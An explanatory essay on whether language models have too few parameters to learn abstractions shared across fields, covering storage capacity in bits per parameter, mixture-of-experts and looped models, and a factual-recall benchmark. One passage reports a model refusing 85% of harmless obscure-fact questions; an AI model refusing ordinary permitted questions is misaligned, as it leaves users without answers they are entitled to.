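# Are Current Language Models Too Small to Learn Abstractions That Span Different Fields?

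## What does it mean to say that a model is too small for cross-domain abstractions?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its training text includes textbooks, journal papers, manuals and arguments from nearly every field, and many of those fields use the same structures under different names. A cross-domain abstraction is a single internal representation of such a structure that the model uses in every field where the structure occurs. Models may lack such abstractions because they have too few parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

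Nobody is sure how far training on text from many fields leads a model to connect ideas across them. In a 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised so much had not yet made a single new connection that led to a discovery. The essayist Gwern Branwen and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton hold opposite views on whether having few parameters prevents a model from forming abstractions or forces it to form them.

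### Parameters, training and loss

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a grid of numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero. The numbers in the grids are the parameters. Training adjusts them from random starting values, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The size of a model is its number of parameters, and a model with a few billion parameters is small by the standards of Quanta Magazine (2025).

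At each position in a training text, the network gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that did come next more probable. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains how to score the predictions. The surprisal of a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit and a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of three. The loss is the average surprisal over a long text, and lower is better. Many papers use natural logarithms and report the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

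Surprisal is also the number of bits a compression program would need to store the token if it could use the model's predictions. Training a predictor is therefore the same task as training a compressor, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes language models in those terms in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity, the measure in the title, is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. Compression gives a first reason to expect abstractions, because a model that learns a regularity once can use it to store text in fewer bits in every field where the regularity recurs.

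But the loss is an average, so it may barely change when a model learns something valuable. Suppose that learning a shared structure raises the probability of one token in every million from 1/8 to 1/2. This saves two bits on that token but lowers the average loss by only 0.000002 bits. Large changes in the loss are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models, on a fixed sample of the company's own code, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Newer models evidently predict code much better, but the curve doesn't show which structures they learned. It also covers only the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss does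 not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns, among other things, to solve science problems and write programs.

### Representations and features

The parameters stay fixed, but the numbers passed between layers change with every input. For each token, a layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which is the network's internal representation of the token in its context. We can picture this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in that space. If one direction stands for French, the further a point lies along it, the more strongly the network represents the text as French.

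In simple cases, a single neuron, one position in the list, represents a feature. The University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* page mentions neurons for the French language and for code syntax, but adds that most neurons seem to take part in several features at once. Researchers therefore can't list what a model has learned by examining its neurons one at a time, but they can compare its representations of different texts. If a model has one feature for growth that slows as it nears a limit, the same direction should appear when it processes text about bacteria and text about sales.

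### Total and active parameters

In many current models only some of the parameters take part in any one prediction. A mixture-of-experts model replaces one component of each layer, the feed-forward network, with several parallel versions of it, the experts. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the standard form. For a token with representation h, a small router scores every expert, keeps the k experts with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs:

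y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h), summed over the k chosen experts,

where Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(h) the weight that the router gives it. The total parameters are all those in the model. The active parameters are those that the model uses for a given token.

A model's total and active parameter counts can differ widely. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, according to NVIDIA (2026). It activates 16 of its 896 experts (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*). As a rule of thumb, the computation a model needs depends on its active parameters, and the amount of knowledge it stores depends on its total parameters (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). For example, Mixtral 8x7B, an older model, has 47 billion total parameters but needs about as much computation to run as an ordinary model with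 13 billion. "Too small" can thus mean having too few total parameters to store a structure or too few active parameters to use it. Kimi K3 might have ample room to store a structure and still use only about a twenty-seventh of its parameters on the token where the structure matters.

### One equation in three fields

The logistic equation is a convenient example of a structure that several fields share:

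dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

Here x is the amount of something, r is its growth rate while it is scarce, and K is its ceiling. Growth is proportional to the current amount times the fraction of K that is still unused.

For bacteria in a dish, x is the number of cells and K the number that the food can support. For a simple epidemic, in which nobody recovers and everybody mixes evenly, x is the number of infected people and K the whole population; as x rises, more and more of each infected person's contacts already have the disease. For a new product that spreads by imitation, x is the number of owners and K the number of people who will ever buy. The causes have little in common, since bacteria run out of food and an epidemic runs out of people to infect. The curve is the same S-shape in each case:

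x(t) = K / (1 + Ae^(−rt)), with A = (K − x₀)/x₀,

where x₀ is the starting amount. So are the consequences. Growth is fastest at x = K/2, where it equals rK/4, and from this one fact it follows that new infections peak when half the population has the disease and that sales to first-time buyers peak when half the eventual buyers own the product.

Sometimes the common form appears only after a change of variables. In 1969 Frank Bass published a model of product adoption in which some people buy without imitating anyone. The model is dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F), where F is the share of eventual buyers who already own the product, p is the strength of independent buying and q is the strength of imitation. Substituting y = F + p/q gives dy/dt = (p + q)y(1 − y/K), with K = 1 + p/q, which is the logistic equation.

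A model can possess this structure at three levels. At the lowest, it can state the equation for bacteria, for epidemics and for products, and can work problems with each. Three separate memories would be enough for this. People's knowledge has often been separated by field in the same way. Pierre-François Verhulst published the equation for human populations in 1838, A. G. McKendrick derived it anew for bacteria in broth in 1911, and Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed rediscovered it for populations in 1920.

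A model has a cross-domain abstraction when it uses one internal representation for several subjects, such as a single representation of saturating growth for bacteria, epidemics and sales. This is a stronger achievement than field-by-field knowledge, and unlike that knowledge, it has a consequence that experimenters can check inside the network. Suppressing the representation should spoil the model's answers about epidemics and sales as well as those about bacteria.

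The most demanding level is to notice a correspondence that nobody has written down. The logistic equation cannot test for this, because its appearances in different fields have been in print for decades and a model may have read about them. The possible gain is large. The economist Robin Hanson observes in *The Promise of Polymath LLMs*, on Overcoming Bias, that someone who knows N fields can look for N(N − 1)/2 intersections between them, or 4,950 for a hundred fields. He hopes that language models could search such pairs for contradictions, but allows that they may not yet reason well enough. A model might also find new correspondences without a shared representation, by writing out what it knows about two fields and comparing them line by line, so its success would be weak evidence about how it stores known correspondences.

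### How much structure is there to learn?

No model of any size could learn the full statistical structure of reality by reading, because text is a partial record and more parameters cannot supply what the data lack. This limit applies to the broader claim that models are too small to capture that structure, if the claim is taken literally. In the interview with Patel, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that text covers much of human activity but does not teach a model to move around in the world. He added that some laboratory know-how is not in any textbook.

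Nor is everything in the text predictable. The expected loss of a model splits into two parts:

expected loss = H + D

H is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor, and D is the additional loss from the model's own errors. Training can reduce D but not H. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give randomly generated access keys in configuration files as an example of content with almost nothing to learn. A model that fails to predict such keys has not missed any structure.

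The same paper complicates this division, because what counts as random depends on the observer's computing power. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator follows a short rule, but it looks like pure noise to any observer who lacks the key and has only realistic computing power. Limited computing power can also give an observer more structure to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, an observer with unlimited power could simulate every cell, but a limited one does better to learn about the moving shapes that emerge and how they interact. Finzi and colleagues thus show that "the full structure" is not a fixed list against which every model can be measured. They do not show that a small model must miss anything, because their argument concerns computation rather than parameter counts.

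Amodei tentatively explains why larger models predict better by suggesting that patterns in language follow a distribution with a long tail. On this account, a model first learns the most common patterns, such as that nouns follow verbs, and learns more of the subtler ones with each tenfold increase in scale. A model may therefore lack the growth rate of an obscure soil bacterium and still have learned every broad pattern of population growth. Whether a cross-domain abstraction is common or rare depends on how one counts. Saturating growth is common if its appearances in ecology, medicine and marketing count as one pattern, but much rarer if a model treats each as a separate fact. The model would need to recognise these as the same pattern before it could benefit from how common the pattern is.

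### Four ways to lack an abstraction

A model that correctly identifies the peak of bacterial growth but not the peak of sales may have any of four defects, only one of which is strictly a lack of capacity.

The model may have no room to store the structure. Amodei compares parameters to a bucket and data to water. If the bucket is full, the model can't store what it needs to recognise saturating growth in three different vocabularies. In that case, adding parameters should help even if the training text stays the same.

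A model large enough to hold a cross-domain abstraction may still never form it, or may lose it during training. Training rewards whatever lowers the average loss, and an abstraction that matters for only a few rare tokens lowers it very little. Amodei described this danger for high-level programming, where the essential tokens may be so rare that their signal is lost in the noise, but did not expect it to stop progress. Different data or a different training objective might fix the problem without a larger model.

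A model could also store separate, unconnected copies of the same abstraction, such as one complete logistic equation for bacteria, another for epidemics and a third for products. Improving one copy would not improve the others. A shortage of room is a poor explanation for this defect, called compartmentalization, because three copies normally take more space than one, and a larger model has more room for duplicates. Models do share mechanisms across domains in some cases. Finzi and colleagues note that circuits a network learns for one kind of data can be useful for seemingly unrelated data, and cite induction heads, small mechanisms that continue a repeated pattern.

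Finally, the model may store the structure once and fail to use it. A question about sales may not activate the representation that a question about bacteria does, or, in a mixture-of-experts model, the router may not select the experts that contain it. Amodei's reply to Patel comes closest to this diagnosis. He said that models already knew a great many things and had "a skill level that's not quite high enough to put them together". Reinforcement learning could raise that skill without adding parameters. A larger network might also raise it, if combining two ideas takes more computation per token than a small network can perform.

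## How much can current models store, and do abstractions use up that room?

If a model's parameters are like a bucket, as Amodei suggested, the model runs out of room only when it needs to learn more than the bucket can hold. Researchers can now measure fairly well how much information a network of a given size can store. Nobody has directly measured how much of that room an abstraction takes up, but several experiments suggest that abstractions need little room compared with facts.

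### Model sizes in late 2026

The largest models with published sizes come from Chinese companies. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter counts for their leading models, so outsiders estimate them from prices, speed, or how many obscure facts the models can reproduce.

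More capable models have not always been larger. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, reputedly had about 1.8 trillion parameters. At the end of 2024, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that its successor GPT-4o had only about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, although both did better than the original GPT-4 on most tests. A small model trained for longer is cheaper to serve to millions of users than a large one. The shrinkage didn't last, at least among open models, which have since passed GPT-4's reputed size. But for a while the best models improved while losing most of their parameters, which counts against the idea that they had been held back by having too few.

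### Counting the bits

Researchers measure a network's capacity in bits by training it on random data whose information content they know exactly, then testing how much of the data it can predict. Suppose every person in a set of invented biographies works for one of 256 companies, chosen at random. Each employer carries eight bits of information, because log₂ 256 = 8. If the trained model gives the right company a probability of 1/2, one bit of surprisal remains, so the model has stored the other seven. Adding up the stored bits over the whole dataset gives the total amount stored.

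Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured capacity in this way with synthetic biographies. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reused the design, in which each invented person has a name, gender, birth date, university, major and employer, and a program inserts these into randomly chosen sentence templates. A person's birth date doesn't help predict their employer, so the model can only memorise. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a sufficiently trained network stores about 2 bits per parameter. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026), this figure applies when the network sees each fact 1,000 times, and it falls to 1 bit with 100 exposures.

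Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, obtained a higher figure using random tokens instead of sentences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704 bits. They trained small networks, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on increasingly large collections of these sequences. The networks memorised small collections completely. As the collections grew, the number of bits stored rose and then levelled off. One network with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences.

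The ceilings came to about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit rather than 16-bit parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so nearly all of the extra precision went unused as storage. The gap between 3.6 and 2 bits probably has something to do with the tasks, since a network trained on random tokens only has to memorise, while one trained on biographies must also learn to read and write the sentences that contain the facts.

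### When memorising gives way to generalising

Real text contains both general patterns and arbitrary details, so a model that completes a passage correctly may have either memorised it or worked it out. For example, a model asked for 2 to the power of 100 could recall the 31 digits from a training page or calculate them. Morris and colleagues separate the two by comparing the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. They count what the reference model can also predict as generalisation, and whatever the trained model predicts better as "unintended memorisation", meaning information about the particular training set.

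Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64-token passages from the web. On small collections, the networks memorised individual passages and predicted new text poorly. Their performance on new text got worse as the collection approached their capacity in bits, then improved rapidly once the collection exceeded it. One theory the researchers offer is that a network that can't store every passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads to general patterns. With large collections, the networks could still reproduce some training passages from their openings, but they reproduced passages they had never seen almost exactly as often, so those successes came from generalisation.

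Performance on new text improved as the data outgrew the network, so a network can learn general patterns even when it is short of room for passages. In these networks, the shortage apparently encouraged that learning. But the patterns they learned were those of ordinary web text within passages of 64 tokens, and the experiment did not test whether a network uses one representation for bacteria and sales.

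### The smallest network that remembers everything

In October 2026, Basareh and colleagues started with a fixed list of facts and searched for the smallest network that could learn it perfectly. Each fact was a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Paris, capital of, France", except that a program chose the objects at random. The network received the first two items and had to produce the third. It succeeded if it reached 100% accuracy and stayed there for 50 consecutive training steps, seeing each fact at most 40,000 times. For each list size, they also searched for the best training settings, because a badly tuned network learns fewer facts than its size allows.

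Their headline result seems to contradict the earlier studies. The width of the network, which is the length of the list of numbers passed between layers, had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts:

d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09,

where d is the smallest sufficient width and N the number of facts. Going from 6,240 facts to 49,920, eight times as many, thus requires only about six more dimensions. If the parameters inside the layers did all the storing, their capacity would be astonishing. At 49,920 facts the single layer had 4,617 parameters, while the list contained about 700,000 bits, or more than 150 bits for each of them.

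However, 99% of the parameters, about 316,000, were in the embedding table, which turns tokens into the numbers that the layers process. Every subject and relation had its own token, and the table had a row of 19 adjustable numbers for each of the 16,643 tokens. Including these parameters lowers the figure to 2.2 bits per parameter. For the six longest lists, Basareh and colleagues measured between 2.04 and 2.19 bits, with signs that the figure was levelling off.

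Another experiment kept the number of facts at 9,216 but used fewer tokens, which made the table smaller. The required width then rose from 6 to about 46, apparently because facts that no longer fit in the table had to be stored in the layer. Storage was roughly 1.8 bits per parameter across all parameters, so moving facts into the layer added little capacity.

In theory, networks could store more per parameter. Tokio Kajitsuka and Issei Sato proved that a number of parameters proportional to √N, apart from logarithmic factors, is enough to memorise N facts. But each parameter would then have to store more bits as N grew, and ordinary training evidently doesn't use numerical precision that well. An estimate of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter therefore describes what current training achieves in small networks, not a law about all possible networks. Nobody has tested it on a network with trillions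 of parameters.

### How much could Kimi K3 hold?

Kimi K3's approximate capacity in bits is its 2.8 trillion total parameters multiplied by the measured bits per parameter, which vary with data, training and architecture. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) note in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Allen-Zhu and Li found only about 1.4 bits per parameter for such models.

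| Conditions of the measurement | Bits per parameter | Kimi K3, trillion bits | Kimi K3, terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 3.6 | 10.1 | 1.26 |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 5.6 | 0.70 |
| Biographies, mixture-of-experts model | 1.4 | 3.9 | 0.49 |
| Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 2.8 | 0.35 |

The usual range is 5.6 to 10.1 trillion bits, but the lower rows may be more accurate for a model of this type, especially for facts that appear only a few dozen times in its training text.

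A training corpus is much larger. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a corpus they put at around 7 terabytes. That is less than four bits per token, which fits compressed text better than plain text. At about four characters per token, the uncompressed corpus would take up some 60 terabytes. Kimi K3 could hold 10 to 18% of the compressed corpus, or 1 to 2% of the uncompressed one. Its capacity comes to 0.4 to 0.7 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens.

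Even the largest open model cannot memorise a corpus of this size, and an 8-billion-parameter model can store only about one two-thousandth of the compressed text. In that sense every current model is too small. But a model doesn't need to store a corpus word for word to learn from it. Grammar, common phrases and repeated explanations make much of the text predictable.

At 2 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 has room for nearly two million textbooks of 1,000 pages each. Such a book contains perhaps 3 million characters. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per character for a reader who knows the language well, so an efficient compressor could fit the book into about 3 million bits. Textbooks leave out much of what experts know, but they contain a good part of the structure that fields share, and the fundamental principles humanity has written down would fill fewer than two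 million of them.

### Why a limit on facts is not a limit on abstractions

A model's capacity in bits limits everything it stores, including abstractions. But the experiments use random facts, which take up the most room because none of them helps to predict another. An abstraction helps to predict many facts, so it can save many times more room than it takes up.

The logistic equation shows how much space a shared abstraction can save. The equation, dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), has 19 characters, or about 150 bits at eight bits per character. Applying it to a field also requires specifying what x, r and K stand for. If each is chosen from a list of 100,000 concepts, that takes about 17 bits apiece, or about 50 bits per field. Storing a separate copy of the equation for each of one hundred fields would then take about 20,000 bits, while storing it once with a hundred sets of labels would take about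 5,200. Both totals are tiny compared with the several trillion bits a model can store.

A neural network will not store an equation this compactly. It also has to recognise saturating growth in a badly worded question and connect the equation with the words for an answer. Nobody knows how many parameters that takes, but a million per abstraction seems a generous estimate. At that size, ten thousand abstractions would occupy 10 billion parameters, about 0.4% of Kimi K3's total. Even if the model needed all of them for every token, which it wouldn't, they would make up about a tenth of its 104 billion active parameters. On these assumptions, storage is not the bottleneck. It would become a serious problem for the largest models only if a typical abstraction took hundreds of millions of parameters, or if there were millions of abstractions.

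The search for the smallest network gives some evidence that regularities save room. Basareh and colleagues made two further kinds of list in which some facts followed from others. In the first, every relation was symmetric, like "sibling of", so half of the facts were mirror images of the rest. In the second, one relation combined the other two, as "grandmother of" combines "mother of" and "parent of", so a third of the facts followed from the rest. For lists of 360 facts or more, the networks needed less width than for random facts.

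Yet this saving appeared only after a thorough search for good training settings. When the researchers tuned just the learning rate and the batch size, as earlier studies had done, networks needed the same width for the structured lists as for the random ones. Under those settings they had apparently memorised "a is the sibling of b" and "b is the sibling of a" as two facts. The data contained the same regularity in both cases, but a smaller network could exploit it only with better training. A developer who saw only the poorly tuned networks could easily have concluded that they needed more parameters rather than better training.

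These were toy relations within a single list, and the researchers inferred that the networks used structure from their size, without looking inside them. Still, the experiment distinguishes between a network having room for a regularity and finding it, which can't be done from the total number of bits.

### Facts and skills in real models

Results from synthetic lists may not hold for large models trained on ordinary text. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, built a relevant benchmark called Incompressible Knowledge Probes, which has 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. An easy question is what the capital of Portugal is, and a harder one is when National Pingtung University of Education was founded (1940). A model can't work out that year by reasoning, so it must guess unless it has stored the answer.

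Each question's tier depends on which of six models, ordered from smallest to largest, answered it correctly. For example, a question is in the third tier if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. In the current version of the study, Li compared the scores of 93 open models with their sizes, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and a linear fit to the logarithm of size explained 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). Estimating a model's size from its score is much less exact, with a 90% prediction interval that runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate.

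Li used it in reverse anyway, for closed models, and the first version of the study became known for an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found two serious problems. First, about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. One asked where Cape Simpson is, but Greenland, Alaska and Antarctica each have a cape of that name. Second, the code rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the study's description. Small models guess a lot, so the penalty for wrong answers should have given them negative scores on the harder tiers. Rounding those scores up narrowed the gap between small and large models. Each additional point of accuracy then seemed to imply a larger jump in size, which inflated the estimates for the largest models.

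Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence took the sixfold change as evidence that the method was too sensitive to arbitrary choices, and did not claim that the new figure was the true size. Li largely agreed in a reply under the LessWrong post. He said he had produced the study, code and dataset with AI agents in about four days, and listed estimates for GPT-5.5 that ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion under different scoring rules. He conceded that "no single point estimate is honest". The revised version of the study drops the penalty, removes 89 faulty questions and puts GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion, with a 90% prediction interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

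Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret, because under the revised scoring a model that declines to answer gets zero, just like one that doesn't know. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for its predecessor, and scored 21.5 points lower overall. That drop probably overstates how much less it knew. For models that often refuse, the benchmark gives a lower limit on knowledge.

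The findings about open models are better supported than the guesses about closed ones. Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed that factual recall rises with the logarithm of parameter count, under every reasonable selection of models they tried. They also agreed that total parameters predict the knowledge of mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters do. But they thought the original comparison exaggerated the difference, because active counts vary little in the sample, which makes them look like worse predictors than they are. A model with 600 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones knows about as much as an ordinary model with 600 billion.

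### What improves without more parameters

The benchmark's most useful result for the question of abstractions concerns change over time. In 2024 Xiao and colleagues proposed the Densing Law, according to which models need fewer and fewer parameters for the same performance. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective size / actual size,

where the effective size is the number of parameters that a reference model would need to match its score. They estimated that the highest density among open models doubles about every 3.3 months. At that pace, a model released a year later would need only about a twelfth of the parameters to do equally well.

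If this held for obscure facts, models of a fixed size should have gained about 15 percentage points a year on Li's questions. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was about 1.6 points a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that require reasoning as well as knowledge, models of a fixed size improved by about 24 points a year.

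Benjamin and Lawrence tested the result on facts in several ways, for instance by allowing for differences between companies and between model families, and it held each time. They are much more critical of the Densing Law. Its creators calibrated it with very small models of their own, and did not separate better use of parameters from the growing amount of computation developers use to train small models. That is a fair objection to the law as a forecast, but it matters less here because more training computation also improves a model without making it larger.

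So facts appear to need parameters, while skills can improve greatly without more of them. A cross-domain abstraction seems more like a skill. For example, the rule that sales of a new product will peak when half the eventual buyers own it applies to countless cases and doesn't have to be stored for each one. This is a reason to expect abstractions to need fewer parameters than facts do. The GPQA trend shows that parameter count has not limited general problem-solving at these sizes, though some of the improvement may come from training on similar questions. It doesn't test whether models can connect different fields, because GPQA questions mostly stay within one science.

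An unanswered factual question also doesn't prove that a model was full. Li's data suggest that how well models learn a fact depends on how often text states it, not simply on how famous its subject is. For the most prominent institutions and places, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. Few of the thousands of pages that mention a famous bridge give the year it opened. Models could miss abstractions for a similar reason. A model may read about bacterial growth and product sales thousands of times each but rarely see a text that mentions the form they share.

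### Using the same parameters several times

If stored knowledge and skill are separate resources, it should be possible to increase one without changing the other. Looped language models do this. An ordinary network sends its input through a stack of layers once, while a looped one sends the output back through the same layers. Four passes through 24 layers take as much computation as one pass through 96, but use only the parameters of 24.

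Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained two such models, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four passes, these matched ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. To find out why, the researchers ran controlled experiments. They trained networks of 1 to 40 million parameters on the synthetic biographies, with up to 500,000 invented people, and showed them each fact 1,000 times. The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they went through their layers once or four times.

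It greatly helped them combine what they had stored. In a task called Mano, a network receives an arithmetic expression in a compact notation and must give the result modulo 23 without writing down intermediate steps. The network has little to memorise, since each operation has only 23 × 23 = 529 possible cases. The hard part is working out the order of operations and carrying each result forward. The researchers trained each network on expressions of every length up to a maximum and tested it at that maximum. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for maximum lengths of 10, 16 and 24 operations, where guessing would succeed about 4% of the time.

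| Layers with their own parameters | Passes | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 | 1 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 12 | 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

A two-layer network solved almost none of the longest expressions when it used its layers once, but 78% of them when it looped through the same layers six times. The looped network also did far better than a twelve-layer network, which does as much computation and has six times as many layers to store things in. The larger network's extra parameters were, if anything, a handicap on this task. Zhu, Wang and colleagues suggest that a network with separate layers must relearn the same procedure at each depth, whereas a looped one learns it once.

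The second task is closer to ordinary knowledge. The networks learned facts about invented people, such as who instructs whom, and then answered questions that required a chain of three facts. Looped networks learned to do this from fewer examples. A likely reason is that information in an ordinary network moves through the layers in only one direction. If the second fact in a chain is stored in an early layer, the computation may already be past that layer by the time the first fact has been retrieved. A looped network runs through the same layers again, so it can still retrieve the second fact. The same limit may apply to a question about sales, where the model must recognise a case of saturating growth, retrieve the rule about the halfway point, and translate the rule into numbers of customers. The model might store everything it needs for these steps but have too few layers to complete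 them.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size*, independently found the same separation. They use the term "virtual logical depth" for the extra layers a network gains by reusing its parameters. To test reasoning, they generated 500,000 school-style mathematics problems with up to 15 steps. A four-layer network with 50 million parameters solved 46.3% of the hardest ones, and running its layers twice raised this to 62.05%. To test knowledge, they trained networks of 5 to 20 million parameters on a sequence of 640,000 random tokens. Reusing parameters made almost no difference to the amount stored.

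Their measure of knowledge records how confident a network is in its predictions, not whether they are right, so a confidently wrong network would appear to know a lot. The sequence also contained only about 10 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the larger network, with 20 million parameters, could have held four times as much, so the sequence was a poor test of its limits. The finding is credible mainly because the biographies, with a sounder measure, led to the same conclusion.

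Reuse also has limits. Ouro's developers trained it with four passes, and adding more made it worse. The smaller model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 67.5% with four passes to 64.5% with eight. All the controlled experiments used small networks and artificial problems, but they do show that a network can fail to combine facts it has room to store, and that more computation can fix this without adding parameters. So when a larger ordinary model connects two ideas better than a smaller one, its greater storage may not be the reason, because it usually also has more layers and does more computation per token.

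### Are models large because they memorise?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, concludes from this kind of separation that current models are so large mainly because developers train them to memorise the internet, much of which is of very poor quality. In his view, most of the parameters are used for memory and relatively few for thinking. He would like to strip away much of the memory and keep what he calls the cognitive core, a model of perhaps a billion parameters that reasons well and looks up facts when it needs them. He expects large models to help build it by rewriting the training data to make it cleaner.

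If Karpathy is right, existing models already have many times the parameters that abstractions need. The evidence on facts partly supports him. Factual recall closely tracks total parameter count and still needs as many parameters as it did several years ago, while problem-solving at a given size has improved rapidly. Ouro suggests that a model with one or two billion parameters can reason better than was once expected at that size.

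But connecting fields may be what a small core does worst. A model can look up the ecology it needs to solve an ecology problem, but it has no reason to look up a marketing result with the same form unless it already stores some information about that result. The facts that Karpathy would remove are also the ones a model needs to find such correspondences. A billion-parameter core could easily store the logistic equation and still miss many of its instances, because it stores too little about the fields in which they occur. Storage could then limit cross-domain abstraction indirectly, by limiting how many fields a model covers well enough to compare, even though the abstractions themselves take up hardly any room.

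## Does a tight parameter budget prevent abstraction or force it?

Even if abstractions need few parameters, a shortage of parameters could affect whether a model forms them. A model with too few might save space by storing a single copy of what several fields have in common, which is roughly Hinton's view. Or it might rely on memorised facts and shortcuts, and learn the general rule only if it had parameters to spare, which is closer to Gwern Branwen's view.

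### The compost heap and the atom bomb

Hinton gave his fullest account in June 2025 on Steven Bartlett's podcast The Diary of a CEO, transcribed by The Singju Post. He had asked GPT-4, before it could search the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. GPT-4 answered that their time and energy scales are very different, but that a heap generates heat faster as it gets hotter and a bomb generates neutrons faster as it produces more of them, which makes both chain reactions.

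In simplified form, each process begins as dx/dt = rx, where x is the heap's excess heat or the number of neutrons in the bomb. The logistic equation reduces to this when x is far below its ceiling. The growth rate r is far larger for the bomb, whose neutrons double in well under a millionth of a second, than for the heap, which warms up over hours or days.

Hinton believes that GPT-4 found this analogy during training because it had to compress what it learned. A person has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, while the model, he said, had only about a trillion and needed to hold thousands of times more knowledge. He argued that compression requires analogies, since the efficient method is to store the idea of a chain reaction once and then store how each case differs from it. In another interview, Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he added that a model doing this must have found hundreds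 of analogies that people haven't noticed, and that creativity comes from seeing them.

Taken strictly, the argument implies that a smaller model should abstract more than a larger one trained on the same text. Hinton doesn't claim this. He told Sana that models get better at reasoning as they grow, and that he expected GPT-4 to become very creative when it got bigger. For him, the shortage of connections explains why models learn common structure at all.

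GPT-4's answer is weak evidence for that explanation. Hinton named both compost and bombs in his question and implied that they were alike, so the model only had to find the resemblance. It could have done so while answering, by comparing what it had learned about each. Someone may also have already published the comparison.

His premise that models are short of room is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on the brain, since even Kimi K3 could hold only a small part of a typical training corpus. Hinton also told Sana about an experiment in which a network favoured a general pattern over individual examples. He trained it to recognise handwritten digits, and its error rate fell to 5% or less even though half the training labels were wrong. The correct labels followed a pattern that the network could learn, and the wrong ones presumably didn't. But handwritten 7s look much alike, whereas descriptions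 of compost and of bombs have few words in common.

### When does sharing save space?

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows when a shared structure takes less room than separate copies. Suppose that m fields share a structure of S bits, and that linking each field to it costs L bits. The link has to recognise the structure in the field's own vocabulary and translate the result back. Then

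separate copies cost mS, and a shared copy costs S + mL.

| Fields (m) | Structure (S) | Link per field (L) | Separate copies | Shared copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 300 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 600 | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 600 | 10,000 | 7,000 |

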